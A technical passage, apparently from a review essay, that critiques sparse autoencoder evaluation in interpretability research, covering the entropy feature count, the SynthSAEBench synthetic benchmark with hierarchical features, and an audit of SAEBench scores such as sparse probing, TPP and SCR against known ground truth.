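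The toy models in the correlation test go up to S = 0.999, where each feature appears a tenth as often as at 0.99. If training then takes ten times as many steps, Bal's set-up would need between 15,000 and 80,000. The loss is also a poor guide to convergence at this sparsity, because with importances of 0.7ⁱ, a model that always outputs zero has a loss of only about 0.001. Bereska and colleagues say they trained to convergence but don't say how they judged it.

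Under-training the toy model would not necessarily lower the correlation between F and the reference value. Both describe the weights as they are, so an SAE could correctly measure a model that has not finished training. Under-training matters when an experimenter uses the model to draw conclusions about sparsity and superposition, or takes the expected number of features as the reference without inspecting the weights.

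Bal's results at the dense end (S = 0) have a different problem. His table lists every feature as dedicated, including all 160 features in the models with 20 neurons. This cannot be right, because at most 20 directions can be mutually perpendicular in 20 dimensions. The likely cause is his altered formula for feature dimensionality, which does not normalize wᵢ in the denominator.

With dense inputs and equal importances, the toy model behaves much like a linear one and preserves 20 dimensions of the input. WᵀW is then close to a projection matrix, which is a matrix equal to its own square. For any such matrix:

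Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² = ‖wᵢ‖²

Bal's score divides ‖wᵢ‖² by this sum, so it is 1 for every feature, however many features share the model's 20 dimensions. The original score equals ‖wᵢ‖² in this case, and averages 1/2 for 40 features, 1/4 for 80 and 1/8 for 160. The same problem probably affects S = 0.3, where Bal classifies 26 per cent of features as dedicated in the 40-feature models but all of them in the 80- and 160-feature models. His conclusion that superposition begins at a lower sparsity in the 40-feature models is therefore unreliable.

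The most extreme models in the diagram, with 160 features and S = 0.99, are the "diffuse sharing" ones, whose long columns make the Frobenius count too high. The extra length probably compensates for a negative bias, which removes small false readings but also lowers the true ones. The entropy of the column lengths does not depend on their overall scale, so it gives a count close to 160 if the columns have similar lengths.

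Whether the network can read back all 160 features depends on how accurate the readings must be. Bal reports a loss of 0.136 and calls it low. A model that always output zero would have a loss of 160 × 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.53. The trained model therefore explains about 74 per cent of the features' variance, far more than the 12.5 per cent that the best linear reader could explain with 20 neurons. If all the features are about equally readable, as the symmetry of the set-up suggests, the count of readable features is 160 with an R² threshold of 0.7 and zero with a threshold of 0.9.

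## Large synthetic benchmarks with correlated and hierarchical features

The models in the tests so far had at most a few hundred features, and in most of them the features were equally common and independent of one another. A language model's features presumably vary in frequency and depend on one another. Some topics come up thousands of times as often as others, a text that mentions Paris is more likely than most to mention France, and every poodle is a dog. The SAEs in the 100-model test also had twice as many latents as there were features, whereas a language model may well have more features than any dictionary trained on it has latents.

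Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* to cover correlated and hierarchical features. Its standard model is a program that generates activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions.

### How the generator builds an activation

The generator first decides which features are present. It draws one number gᵢ per feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and feature i fires if its number is above a threshold:

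gᵢ > τᵢ, where τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the intended firing rate, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q. The threshold is 1.28 for a feature that should fire on 10 per cent of inputs and 3.29 for one that should fire on 0.05 per cent.

This method lets the generator correlate features without changing how often each one fires. It builds every gᵢ from 25 random numbers shared by all the features and one specific to feature i. Features with similar weights on the shared numbers tend to fire together. In the standard model the weights are small, and the correlation between two of the gᵢ is typically about 0.05, positive or negative. These correlations are mild. Two independent features that each fire on 10 per cent of inputs would fire together on 1 per cent of them, and a positive correlation of 0.05 raises that to 1.15 per cent.

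Each feature that fires then receives a strength:

cᵢ = max(0, μᵢ + σᵢε)

Here ε is a fresh draw from the same normal distribution. The mean μᵢ falls from 5.0 for the most common feature to 4.0 for the rarest, and σᵢ is usually below 1.

The third step imposes a hierarchy on about two thirds of the features. These form 128 trees of 85 features each, with every parent having four children, for three generations below the root. A child can be present only if its parent is, as with "poodle" and "dog". If several siblings fire at once, the generator keeps one at random and removes the others, because a dog can't be both a poodle and a husky. It also scales each remaining child by its parent's strength, so if "dog" is 20 per cent stronger than usual, "poodle" is too.

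Finally, the generator multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant vector b:

x = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

The directions are random, apart from a short optimisation that pushes them slightly apart. For a typical feature, the closest of the other 16,383 directions has an absolute cosine of about 0.15. The usual approximation for random directions, √(2 ln M / N), gives 0.16. (The version printed in *SynthSAEBench* lacks the 2 and gives 0.11.)

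Firing rates follow a curve like Zipf's law for words. The i-th most common feature fires at a rate that falls roughly as 1/√i, from 40 per cent of inputs down to 0.05 per cent. An average input contains 34 features. This average, the L0, follows from the firing rates and the hierarchy, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not set it directly.

They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. They reason that SAEs for language models are probably always narrower than the true feature set, whose size nobody knows. Giving the SAE exactly 16,384 latents would rely on information that a researcher with a real model does not have.

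### Two scores for recovery

The two main scores compare latents with ground-truth features. GT-MCC (ground-truth mean correlation coefficient) measures how closely their directions match. It pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total absolute cosine, and averages the cosines of the pairs. GT-F1 measures how well each latent's firing detects the feature closest to it in direction. Precision is the fraction of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, recall is the fraction of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). GT-F1 is the average F1 over all latents.

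In an example with two perpendicular features, A and B, and two latents, the first latent has a cosine of 0.96 with A and 0.28 with B, and the second has 0.80 with A and 0.60 with B. Pairing the first with A and the second with B gives the higher total cosine, so GT-MCC is (0.96 + 0.60)/2 = 0.78.

For GT-F1, however, both latents are closest to A. Suppose A is present on 100 inputs. The first latent fires on 80 of them and on 20 inputs without A, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. The second fires on 50 of the 100 and nowhere else, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.67. GT-F1 is then 0.73, although no latent was scored as a detector of B. The duplication does show up in a third score, uniqueness, which is the number of distinct features that latents are closest to divided by the number of latents. Here it is 1/2.

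These three scores measure the quality of an SAE's latents, not whether the dictionary is the right size. GT-MCC averages over the smaller of M and D, and the other two average over latents, so none of them penalises an SAE for features it has too few latents to represent. An SAE with 4,096 latents could get a perfect 1 on all three while missing 12,288 features.

### Reconstruction and recovery come apart

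Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million activations each, with L0 between 15 and 45 and five random starts per setting. For the kinds that use a sparsity penalty, a controller adjusted the penalty coefficient λ during training until L0 reached its target, so that the SAEs were not compared at an arbitrary λ.

Three of the five SAE types, L1, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, have already come up. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations as well as possible from its first 128 latents alone, and likewise from its first 512, its first 2,048 and all 4,096. This pushes general features into the early latents. A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left, for k steps in total.

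The results that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso publish alongside the benchmark include these averages at an L0 of 25:

| SAE | GT-F1 | GT-MCC | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The scores barely vary between random starts, with a standard deviation below 0.005 in every case. This is an advantage over benchmarks on language models, where noise can hide the difference between two architectures.

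Matching Pursuit reconstructs the activations best but has the worst detectors. Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents on both recovery scores but reconstruct worse than every other kind except L1. A rough calculation from the published settings helps explain this pattern. An SAE with a perfect latent for each of the 4,096 most common features would explain about 77 per cent of the variance, because the rest comes from features that have no latent. An SAE that explains 84 per cent must therefore be using its latents for something besides those features. The Matryoshka SAE explains 78 per cent, which is close to what a correct SAE would explain.

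The structure of the data may also favour Matryoshka SAEs. The benchmark has 128 roots, which are also its 128 most common features, and the first Matryoshka group has 128 latents. Nobody designing an SAE for a language model would know where to end the first group. Varying the number of roots while keeping the groups fixed would show how much of the Matryoshka SAEs' lead depends on this match.

No SAE in the original comparison scored above about 0.88 on GT-F1 at any L0. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, as it does in language models. The best L0 for BatchTopK was also lower than the true number of active features would suggest. About 25 of the 4,096 most common features are active per input, but GT-F1 was 0.82 at an L0 of 20 and 0.73 at 25. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to feature absorption, in which the latent for a child feature also takes on part of the parent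 feature's direction. The "poodle" latent then reconstructs both "poodle" and "dog", the "dog" latent doesn't activate on poodles, and the SAE needs fewer active latents than there are active features.

Supervised classifiers do much better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression for each of the 4,096 most common features, using the true firings as labels, and the average F1 was 0.974. A linear readout can therefore detect these features from the activations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAEs, though, because each classifier had a threshold tuned to maximise its F1, whereas a latent counted as firing whenever it was above zero. Some of the gap may come from weak spurious activations that a higher threshold would remove.

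Later work nearly closed the gap. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin described having Claude Opus 4.6 run experiments on the benchmark in a loop, with occasional suggestions. Within about two days, it had raised GT-F1 to 0.97 and GT-MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Among other changes, it used an encoder that refines its first estimate of the latents, adapted from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning. With more than three refinement steps, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the features less well. A commenter reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which switches off any active latent whose removal would barely hurt the reconstruction. This result is consistent with spurious activations being a large part of the problem.

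Chanin suspected that some of the gain came from tuning to this one synthetic model. Tests on language models had given mixed results, and one version of the new encoder worked on the benchmark but seemed to break on language models.

GT-MCC stayed well below 1 even with nearly perfect detectors, and the narrow dictionary explains at least part of this. Suppose a feature has a latent but its four children do not. Whenever the parent is present, one child is present at the same strength, and each child is equally likely. The latent that minimises reconstruction error then points along the parent plus a quarter of each child, which has a cosine of 0.89 with the parent. When Chanin gave a 4,096-latent decoder the true feature activations and trained only its directions, GT-MCC reached only about 0.87.

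This complicates one of the conclusions in *SynthSAEBench*. The benchmark's features are directions by construction, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the bottleneck to SAE architectures and training rather than to the hypothesis that features are directions. The later F1 scores support this conclusion for firing, but most of the remaining shortfall in direction seems to come from having too few latents for the features. No architecture trained purely on reconstruction is likely to fix that. They regard this mixing as part of the problem that SAEs should solve. That is a fair goal, but a run with 16,384 latents would separate the effect of too few latents from the effect of architecture and training.

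### Changing one property at a time

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the generator's settings, mostly with SAEs at an L0 of 25. Superposition had the clearest effect. They kept the 16,384 features and reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which raises the typical cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbor from about 0.11 to 0.26. As overlap increased, four of the five kinds of SAE explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its GT-MCC and GT-F1 fell. More overlap creates more ways to build an activation out of wrong directions, which a flexible encoder like Matching Pursuit can use.

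Stronger correlations between features slightly lowered GT-F1 and raised the variance explained, with mixed effects on GT-MCC. This agrees with their earlier finding that SAEs mix features that occur together. But the test probably covered a narrower range of correlations than the range of settings implies. They varied the scale of the correlation weights from 0 to 0.25, and the generator shrinks all the weights whenever the shared part of any gᵢ would exceed 99 per cent of its variance. With 16,384 features and 25 shared numbers, that limit takes effect at a scale of about 0.125, so every higher setting gives roughly the same typical correlation, about 0.08.

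A similar problem affects the test of how many numbers the features share. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied this number from 1 to 100, found almost no effect, and said that it changes the pattern of correlations but not their strength. By their formula, however, the typical correlation is the squared scale times the square root of the number shared, so it rose tenfold, from 0.006 to 0.056. Even the higher value is weak, so the small effects in these two tests provide little evidence about strongly correlated features, apart from those in the trees.

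Raising the standard deviation of feature strengths from 0.5 to 10 improved one recovery score, GT-MCC, and reduced the other, GT-F1, for every kind of SAE. At the high end of this range, the L1 SAE had the best GT-MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain that strong activations make a feature's direction stand out, while weak ones are hard to tell from interference.

The lower F1 may have a second cause. Activation strengths have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, so 31 per cent of them are negative, and the generator sets these to zero. When a parent is set to zero, its children are too. Applying these rules throughout the trees lowers the true L0 from 34 to about 16, but the SAEs still activate 25 latents per input. They would therefore have too many false firings even if weak activations were easy to detect.

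The general ordering held under the remaining changes. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered all the firing rates and reduced the SAEs' L0 in proportion, Matryoshka SAEs still had the best recovery and Matching Pursuit the best reconstruction. The same was true for deeper trees with two children per feature and six generations, though these trees also started from 128 roots.

### What the entropy count would return

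Nobody appears to have published a test of the entropy count on data of this kind. Bereska and colleagues point to the success of entropy in other fields, such as measuring how concentrated an investment portfolio is. But an investor has a complete list of the holdings, while an SAE with 4,096 latents has room for only a quarter of the 16,384 features.

We can still calculate what F should be in an idealised case. Suppose that each feature has its own perfect latent, and that the i-th largest share of total activation is proportional to i^(−1/2). The sum of i^(−1/2) up to M is about 2√M, so the shares are:

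pᵢ ≈ 1 / (2√(Mi))

The entropy is the average of −log pᵢ, weighted by the shares. It equals log 2 + ½ log M plus half the weighted average of log i, which is log M − 2. Therefore:

H ≈ log(2M) − 1

F ≈ 2M/e ≈ 0.74M

For the benchmark's 16,384 features, F is about 12,000, or almost 16 per neuron. A count from an SAE with 4,096 latents can't exceed 4,096. If the SAE's latents perfectly matched the 4,096 most common features, the same formula with D in place of M would give about 3,000.

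The more serious problem is that F no longer depends on M. A model with 8,000 features and one with 80,000 would both give an F of about 3,000 if their most common features followed the same curve. The strongest argument for F earlier was that it could compare networks under identical SAE settings. But when the dictionary is narrower than both feature sets, those settings can make two very different networks look the same.

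The benchmark's actual rates differ from this idealised curve. A pure i^(−1/2) curve that starts at 40 per cent would end at 0.31 per cent, but the benchmark sets the rarest features' rate at 0.05 per cent. The generator rescales the curve to fit both ends, which makes rare features rarer. If the rescaling is linear, F for a full-sized perfect dictionary falls to about 8,000.

The hierarchy then lowers many rates further. For example, the last of the 128 roots has a set rate of 3.3 per cent, and its four children have 1.3 per cent each. The children's set rates add up to 5.3 per cent, but their actual rates can't total more than 3.3 per cent, because they never fire without their parent or alongside one another. The generator tries to compensate for such losses, but Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data* says that full compensation may be impossible. Without the hierarchy, the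 rescaled rates would add up to 59 active features per input. Accounting for the hierarchy reduces this to 34, with 25 from the 4,096 most common features, and both figures match the published ones.

With these corrected rates and the average strengths, the estimates are:

| Firing rates | F with 16,384 perfect latents | F with perfect latents for the 4,096 most common features |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised i^(−1/2) | 12,000 | 3,000 |
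| Estimated actual rates | 5,000 | 1,750 |

So even for a perfect full-sized dictionary, F would be less than a third of the number of features, because it gives little weight to rare ones. For a perfect dictionary of the recommended size, F would be about a ninth of the number of features. Trained SAEs would give different values, since their latents mix features and absorb parents into children, but it is hard to predict whether F would be higher or lower.

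An experiment with the benchmark's software could settle this with fairly little compute. The software can generate data with 128 to about a million features, and training one SAE on the standard model takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end processor. An experimenter could raise M from 4,096 to 65,536, hold the true L0 at 34 by lowering the firing rates, and train SAEs of several widths on each version. Holding L0 fixed would also remove the weakness of the 100-model test, where input sparsity could have driven both F and the reference value. If F rose with M only while the dictionary was wider than the feature set, the calculation above would be roughly right.

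### Failing an easy test

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a best case for SAEs. Its features are directions, they add up linearly, and the SAE gets as many samples as it needs. They argue that if a method can't recover features under these conditions, there is little reason to expect it to work on a language model. A good score is a minimum requirement and does not show that the method will transfer to language models.

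The argument is convincing for the properties that make the benchmark easier than a real network, but other properties could make it harder. The benchmark's feature directions are random, whereas a trained network can learn its own. Small toy models learn to place features in opposite pairs and pentagons, and a larger network might learn directions that interfere less for features that often occur together. An SAE could then fail on the benchmark because of interference that the real network avoids.

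The realistic amount of interference is also a guess. In the benchmark, the cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour is typically 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend this as roughly what a billion features would have in about 2,000 dimensions, near the width of Gemma-2-2b. But the closest neighbour is usually inactive, and most of the error in reading a feature comes from the features that are active. With random directions, the benchmark's 34 active features in 768 dimensions produce an error of about 21 per cent of a feature's strength. If Gemma-2-2b had 200 active features in its 2,304 dimensions, near the L0 at which SAEs did best in their earlier study, the error would be 29 per cent. The benchmark would then be too easy, though nobody knows whether 200 is right.

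Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they cannot calibrate these settings because nobody knows the true features of a language model. They list the number of features, the amount of superposition, the strength of correlations and the degree of hierarchy as unknowns, and add that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. A test of SAE architectures only needs 16,384 features to be enough to make it difficult, but a measure of feature count is supposed to find that number.

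## Testing benchmark scores against synthetic ground truth

Researchers can also use known features to test SAE quality scores. A valid score should rank SAEs roughly by how well they recover the true features. In May 2026, Chanin checked several scores this way on the synthetic model with 16,384 features. None of the scores is a feature count, but the audit includes controls that the 100-model test of the entropy count lacked.

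The scores come from *SAEBench*, a widely used benchmark for SAEs trained on language models. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), including Chanin, combined eight scores because no single one seemed adequate, and applied them to more than 200 SAEs.

### Three scores for an SAE

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents alone can detect a concept, such as a text being in French. The researcher picks the k latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a simple classifier, or probe, on only those latents. The score is the probe's accuracy on new texts.

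Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether deleting one concept leaves related concepts intact. The researcher trains a probe for each of several professions, finds the N latents that matter most to one probe, such as the dentist probe, and sets those latents to zero. The score is the fall in that probe's accuracy minus the average fall in the other probes' accuracy. If the dentist probe drops from 95 to 70 per cent and the other probes drop from 95 to 93, TPP is 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23.

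Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a deliberately biased probe. The probe learns to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender, profession or both. The researcher sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much better the probe then recognises professions in a balanced set of biographies:

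SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the probe's accuracy before the deletion, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained without the bias. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues tried this on Pythia-70M with architects and journalists in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024). The best SAE raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.88. If an unbiased probe reached 0.93, that SAE would have an SCR of (0.88 − 0.63)/(0.93 − 0.63), or about 0.83.

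N has no natural value. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues raised it until different SAEs had significantly different scores, settling on 50 for Gemma-2-2b, and called the best choice an open problem. The main results of *SAEBench* use 20, and Chanin treats 10 as standard. Even when the scores at a given N differ clearly, they may rank the SAEs in the wrong order.

### The SAEs and the tasks

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic activations, one for each combination of five architectures (L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit) and seven values of L0 from 15 to 45. Each SAE has 4,096 latents, so the audit assumes that it learns roughly the 4,096 most common features and cannot learn the other 12,288.

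Four more SAEs serve as controls. The oracle has one latent for each of the 4,096 most common features, with the true direction and the true activation. The other three are damaged versions of a JumpReLU SAE:

- One has random weights.
- One has random weights and a threshold that keeps about 25 latents active per input, as in the original.
- One has the original weights with the rows of the decoder shuffled, so each latent still fires on the same inputs but adds another latent's direction to the reconstruction.

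Matching L0 matters because an untrained SAE can score well just by being dense. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that an untrained SAE did relatively well on TPP, probably because about 9,000 of its latents were active at once in a layer with only 2,304 dimensions.

The tasks imitate those of the original benchmark. There are 92 probing tasks, 60 groups of four sibling features for TPP, and between 9 and 12 pairs of features for SCR, depending on the random draw. Some probing tasks combine two or three features with "and" or "or", because a human concept doesn't always match a single feature. For example, a network might represent "the letter L" with one feature for the capital and another for the lower-case letter.

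Some tasks serve as a negative control because they involve only features the SAE cannot learn. A high score on these tasks would mean that the score depends on something other than the features the SAE has learned. SCR has no such control, because rare features hardly ever occur together.

For the same reason, SCR covers only a small part of the dictionary. Both features in a pair had to fire together on at least 100 of 60,000 inputs. Two independent features meet this condition if each fires on about 4 per cent of inputs, and only about a hundred of the 16,384 features fire that often.

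### Correlations with recovery

The table gives each score's Spearman correlation with GT-MCC, which measures how well latent directions match true directions, across the 35 trained SAEs. The three columns are for k = 1, 4 and 16 in sparse probing, and for N = 10, 100 and 500 in TPP and SCR.

| Score | Features in the task | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | One, within reach | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
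| Sparse probing | Combination, within reach | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| Sparse probing | Combination, partly out of reach | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Sparse probing | One, out of reach | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| Sparse probing | Combination, out of reach | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |
| TPP | Within reach | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP | Out of reach | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR | Within reach | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

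Sparse probing does best. Its accuracy tracks recovery when the probed features are ones that the SAEs could have learned, and much less when they are not. But accuracy on single features saturates. With k = 16, nearly every trained SAE detects the learnable ones with an accuracy above 0.99, although the SAEs' GT-MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. The remaining differences in accuracy are too small to rank the SAEs well. Combinations of features are harder to detect, which probably explains why the correlation between accuracy and recovery keeps rising with k for them.

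TPP has no correlation with GT-MCC at its standard setting of N = 10, but the correlation is higher on the negative control. Chanin suggests that TPP responds to mixing between features inside and outside the dictionary. Small samples may also contribute to the result. The audit's target is 2,000 examples of each sibling feature, but at the benchmark's firing rates, a pool of 60,000 inputs contains fewer than 500 examples of any feature at that level of the hierarchy.

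Better SAEs tend to score higher on SCR at N = 10 but lower at N = 500. The correlation between SAE quality and SCR is already −0.31 at N = 50, the value used in the 2024 experiments on Gemma.

Some of these correlations could come from L0, just as input sparsity could explain the entropy count's correlation. Among these SAEs, GT-MCC tends to rise or level off as L0 increases, while GT-F1, which measures whether latents fire at the right times, mostly falls. A score that increased with L0 would therefore correlate positively with GT-MCC and negatively with GT-F1. TPP at N = 500 fits this pattern, with correlations of +0.60 and −0.49. On Gemma-2-2b, Karvonen and colleagues also found that TPP gives higher scores to SAEs with unusually high L0, above 400.

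L0 is a less likely explanation for the other main results. Sparse probing of combinations within reach, at k = 16, correlates positively with both GT-MCC and GT-F1 (+0.87 and +0.51), and SCR at N = 500 correlates negatively with both (−0.64 and −0.42). The audit's design allows a direct check, comparing the five kinds of SAE separately at each L0, but Chanin does not report one.

### What the controls add

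At N = 10, the oracle, which is perfect by construction, gets a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This problem could not show up in SCR's respectable correlation of +0.65, because the correlation includes only trained SAEs and none of them is close to perfect.

A perfect SAE can be outscored, as the following example shows. Suppose a biased probe adds one point each for the target feature and the spurious feature, and outputs yes when the total is above 1. It classifies its biased training data perfectly, because the total there is always 2 or 0. On balanced data, inputs with only one of the features have a total of about 1, so the probe gets half of them wrong and its accuracy is 75 per cent.

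If a perfect SAE deletes the spurious feature, every input with the target has a total of about 1 and every input without it has a total of 0. The probe misclassifies half of the inputs with the target, so its accuracy is still 75 per cent and SCR is 0. If an imperfect SAE deletes only half of the spurious feature's contribution, the probe makes errors only when the target occurs alone, and its accuracy rises to 87.5 per cent.

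The audit's probes must differ from the one in this example, since the oracle still did better than most trained SAEs. But the example shows a flaw in any procedure that deletes latents without readjusting the probe's threshold. The flaw may matter less for gender in real text. If an SAE has one latent for male words and another for female words, deleting both leaves the total near the middle, where the threshold already is. The synthetic test may therefore make SCR look worse than it is on language models.

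Chanin also made two of the damaged versions from a published SAE with about 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2b, and added three scores that the synthetic test did not cover. One is sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5. Another is automated interpretability, in which one language model describes a latent and a second uses the description to predict when the latent fires. The third, RAVEL, tests whether changing latents can alter one fact in the model's predictions, such as the country Paris is in, without altering another, such as the language people speak there.

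| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random, same L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins the reconstruction but leaves the first three scores unchanged, because they depend only on when latents fire. These include sae-probes, which Chanin considers the most reliable. TPP and SCR, which the audit recommends against, drop to about zero. The evidence for TPP's drop is weaker than for SCR's, because the original SAE's TPP score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.029.

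The random SAE has learned nothing, yet its sparse probing accuracy of 0.744 could be mistaken for that of a mediocre but working SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter baselines, in which either the directions or the activation patterns of the SAEs were kept at random values. These baselines scored 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.72 and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

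The shuffled decoder also shows a weakness in the audit's own ground truth. Shuffling only changes which latent has which direction, so GT-MCC and sparse probing scores stay the same, and both would give a useless SAE a good score. GT-F1 would fall because it also depends on when each latent fires. The silent latents that Bal found show that matching by direction alone has the same weakness in trained SAEs.

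This makes one of the audit's rules too lenient. Chanin counts a score as successful if it tracks either GT-MCC or GT-F1, since they measure different aspects of quality. Sparse probing of single features within reach, at k = 16, passes because its correlation with GT-MCC is +0.49, although its correlation with GT-F1 is −0.22.

### Repeat runs and training on a real model

The rest of the audit uses Gemma-2-2b, whose true features are unknown. Chanin ran each score five times on one SAE with different random seeds, so any difference between the runs was noise. TPP at N = 10 averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. By the audit's formula, the TPP scores of two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.04, more than the average score, to reliably tell the SAEs apart from one run of each. For sae-probes with k = 5, a difference of 0.008 is enough.

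The audit compares noise levels by dividing each standard deviation by the mean, which makes accuracy scores look less noisy than they are. Sparse probing with k = 1 has a mean of 0.722 and a standard deviation of 0.009, or 1.2 per cent of the mean, while SCR at N = 10 has a mean of 0.174 and a standard deviation of 0.008, or 4.4 per cent. But guessing between two equally common classes already gives an accuracy of 0.5. As a share of the improvement over guessing, sparse probing's noise is also about 4 per cent.

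The training test assumes that a good score rises as an SAE learns. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each and scored them at intervals. At N = 50 and above, SCR fell during training for all four, consistent with its negative correlations on synthetic data. At N = 10, it fell for both BatchTopK SAEs.

The two tests disagree on TPP. During training, TPP rose at N = 10 for all four SAEs and fell at N = 50 and above. On synthetic data, its correlation with GT-MCC was near zero at N = 10 and clearly positive at N = 100 and 500. So no setting of TPP passes both tests. The audit's introduction says that TPP gets worse the more an SAE trains, but this is true only at N = 50 and above.

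The 2024 experiments found that both scores improve with training, even at N = 50. This is compatible with the slow decline found in the audit, because the audit's slopes leave out the first 100 million tokens and so miss the early rise. Karvonen and colleagues trained for only 200 million tokens, and most of the improvement in SCR came in the first 20 million.

The decline might also be real. All four SAEs had an L0 of 50 or 100, well below the roughly 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favoured for this model in earlier work, so training could have made the SAEs' features worse while improving reconstruction. Running the same test on synthetic data and computing GT-MCC and GT-F1 at every checkpoint would show whether the features get worse or the score is wrong.

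A harder test used four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one training setting, with three random starts each. The choice of variant explained more than 20 per cent of the variance in only 7 of 34 scores. For both SCR and TPP at N = 10, the variant with the best score was different for each random start, although this would happen 38 per cent of the time by chance. The ranking by reconstruction error was the same for all three starts, although the synthetic tests showed that reconstruction error is a poor guide to recovery.

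### Changing the synthetic data

A score might pass or fail because of the particular data Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose to generate. Chanin therefore repeated the synthetic test on three variants of the generator. The first halves the firing rates, the second multiplies them by 1.5, and the third multiplies the standard deviation of feature strengths by 2.5. Each variant has five newly trained SAEs, three damaged ones and an oracle.

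Among the trained SAEs, the correlation between SCR at N = 10 and GT-MCC was +0.90 with more variable strengths, +0.30 with halved rates and −0.10 with raised rates. Chanin argues that this range is far too wide to come from the random choice of tasks, and considers it a major failure of SCR.

Five SAEs are too few to support this conclusion. There are 120 ways to rank five items, and 5 of them have a correlation of at least 0.90 with a given order, so a score unrelated to quality would reach +0.90 or higher about 4 per cent of the time (two-sided p = 0.08). Only a perfect or perfectly reversed ranking of five SAEs is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

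The usual approximation for confidence intervals leads to the same conclusion. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.99 for the correlation of +0.90, and from −0.91 to +0.87 for the correlation of −0.10. A test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.13, before correcting for the choice of the highest and lowest of the three.

The choice of tasks also adds noise. On the standard generator, SCR's correlation across all 39 SAEs, including the controls, was 0.79 for one draw of tasks but averaged 0.64 over three draws, so the other two averaged about 0.57. Each variant had only one draw, so the range includes some of this noise, as stated in the audit's limitations section.

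Chanin does not count a similar result for sparse probing as a failure. With halved firing rates, sparse probing's correlation among the five trained SAEs was 0.00, which Chanin attributes to an irregular relation between GT-MCC and L0 on that variant. That may be right, but SCR's −0.10 could also have a cause other than a failure of the metric.

Including the controls in a small panel can instead inflate a score's correlation with GT-MCC. A score that puts the two random SAEs last and the oracle first, but orders the other six at random, still has an average correlation of about 0.7 across all nine. Sparse probing with halved rates, for example, has a correlation of +0.68 across the full panel but 0.00 among the trained SAEs. TPP's full-panel correlations of +0.65 to +0.77 on the three variants are therefore not evidence that it can rank trained SAEs.

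The variants may also change the tasks. If the SCR pairs still had to occur together 100 times in 60,000 inputs, halving the firing rates would limit the pairs to roughly the 25 most common features, and raising the rates would allow about 200. SCR's correlation could then change because the pairs contain different features.

The result may well depend on the generator, but these panels can't establish that. An easy first step would be to draw many sets of five from the 35 SAEs on the standard generator and see how widely SCR's correlation varies. If it often ranged from −0.10 to +0.90, sampling alone could explain the differences between the variants. The change of sign between N = 10 and N = 500 has much better support, because it comes from all 35 SAEs. If the SAEs are treated as independent, the 95 per cent intervals for the correlation are 0.40 to 0.81 at N = 10 and −0.81 to −0.38 at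 N = 500.

### The same checks for a feature count

Researchers could run these checks on the entropy count F with modest computing time. Chanin trained all 35 synthetic SAEs in less than 20 hours on one high-end processor.

Testing the oracle would separate errors in the formula from errors in the SAE. Its F on this data would be only about 1,750 by the earlier estimate, so better SAE training could not make F a literal count of features.

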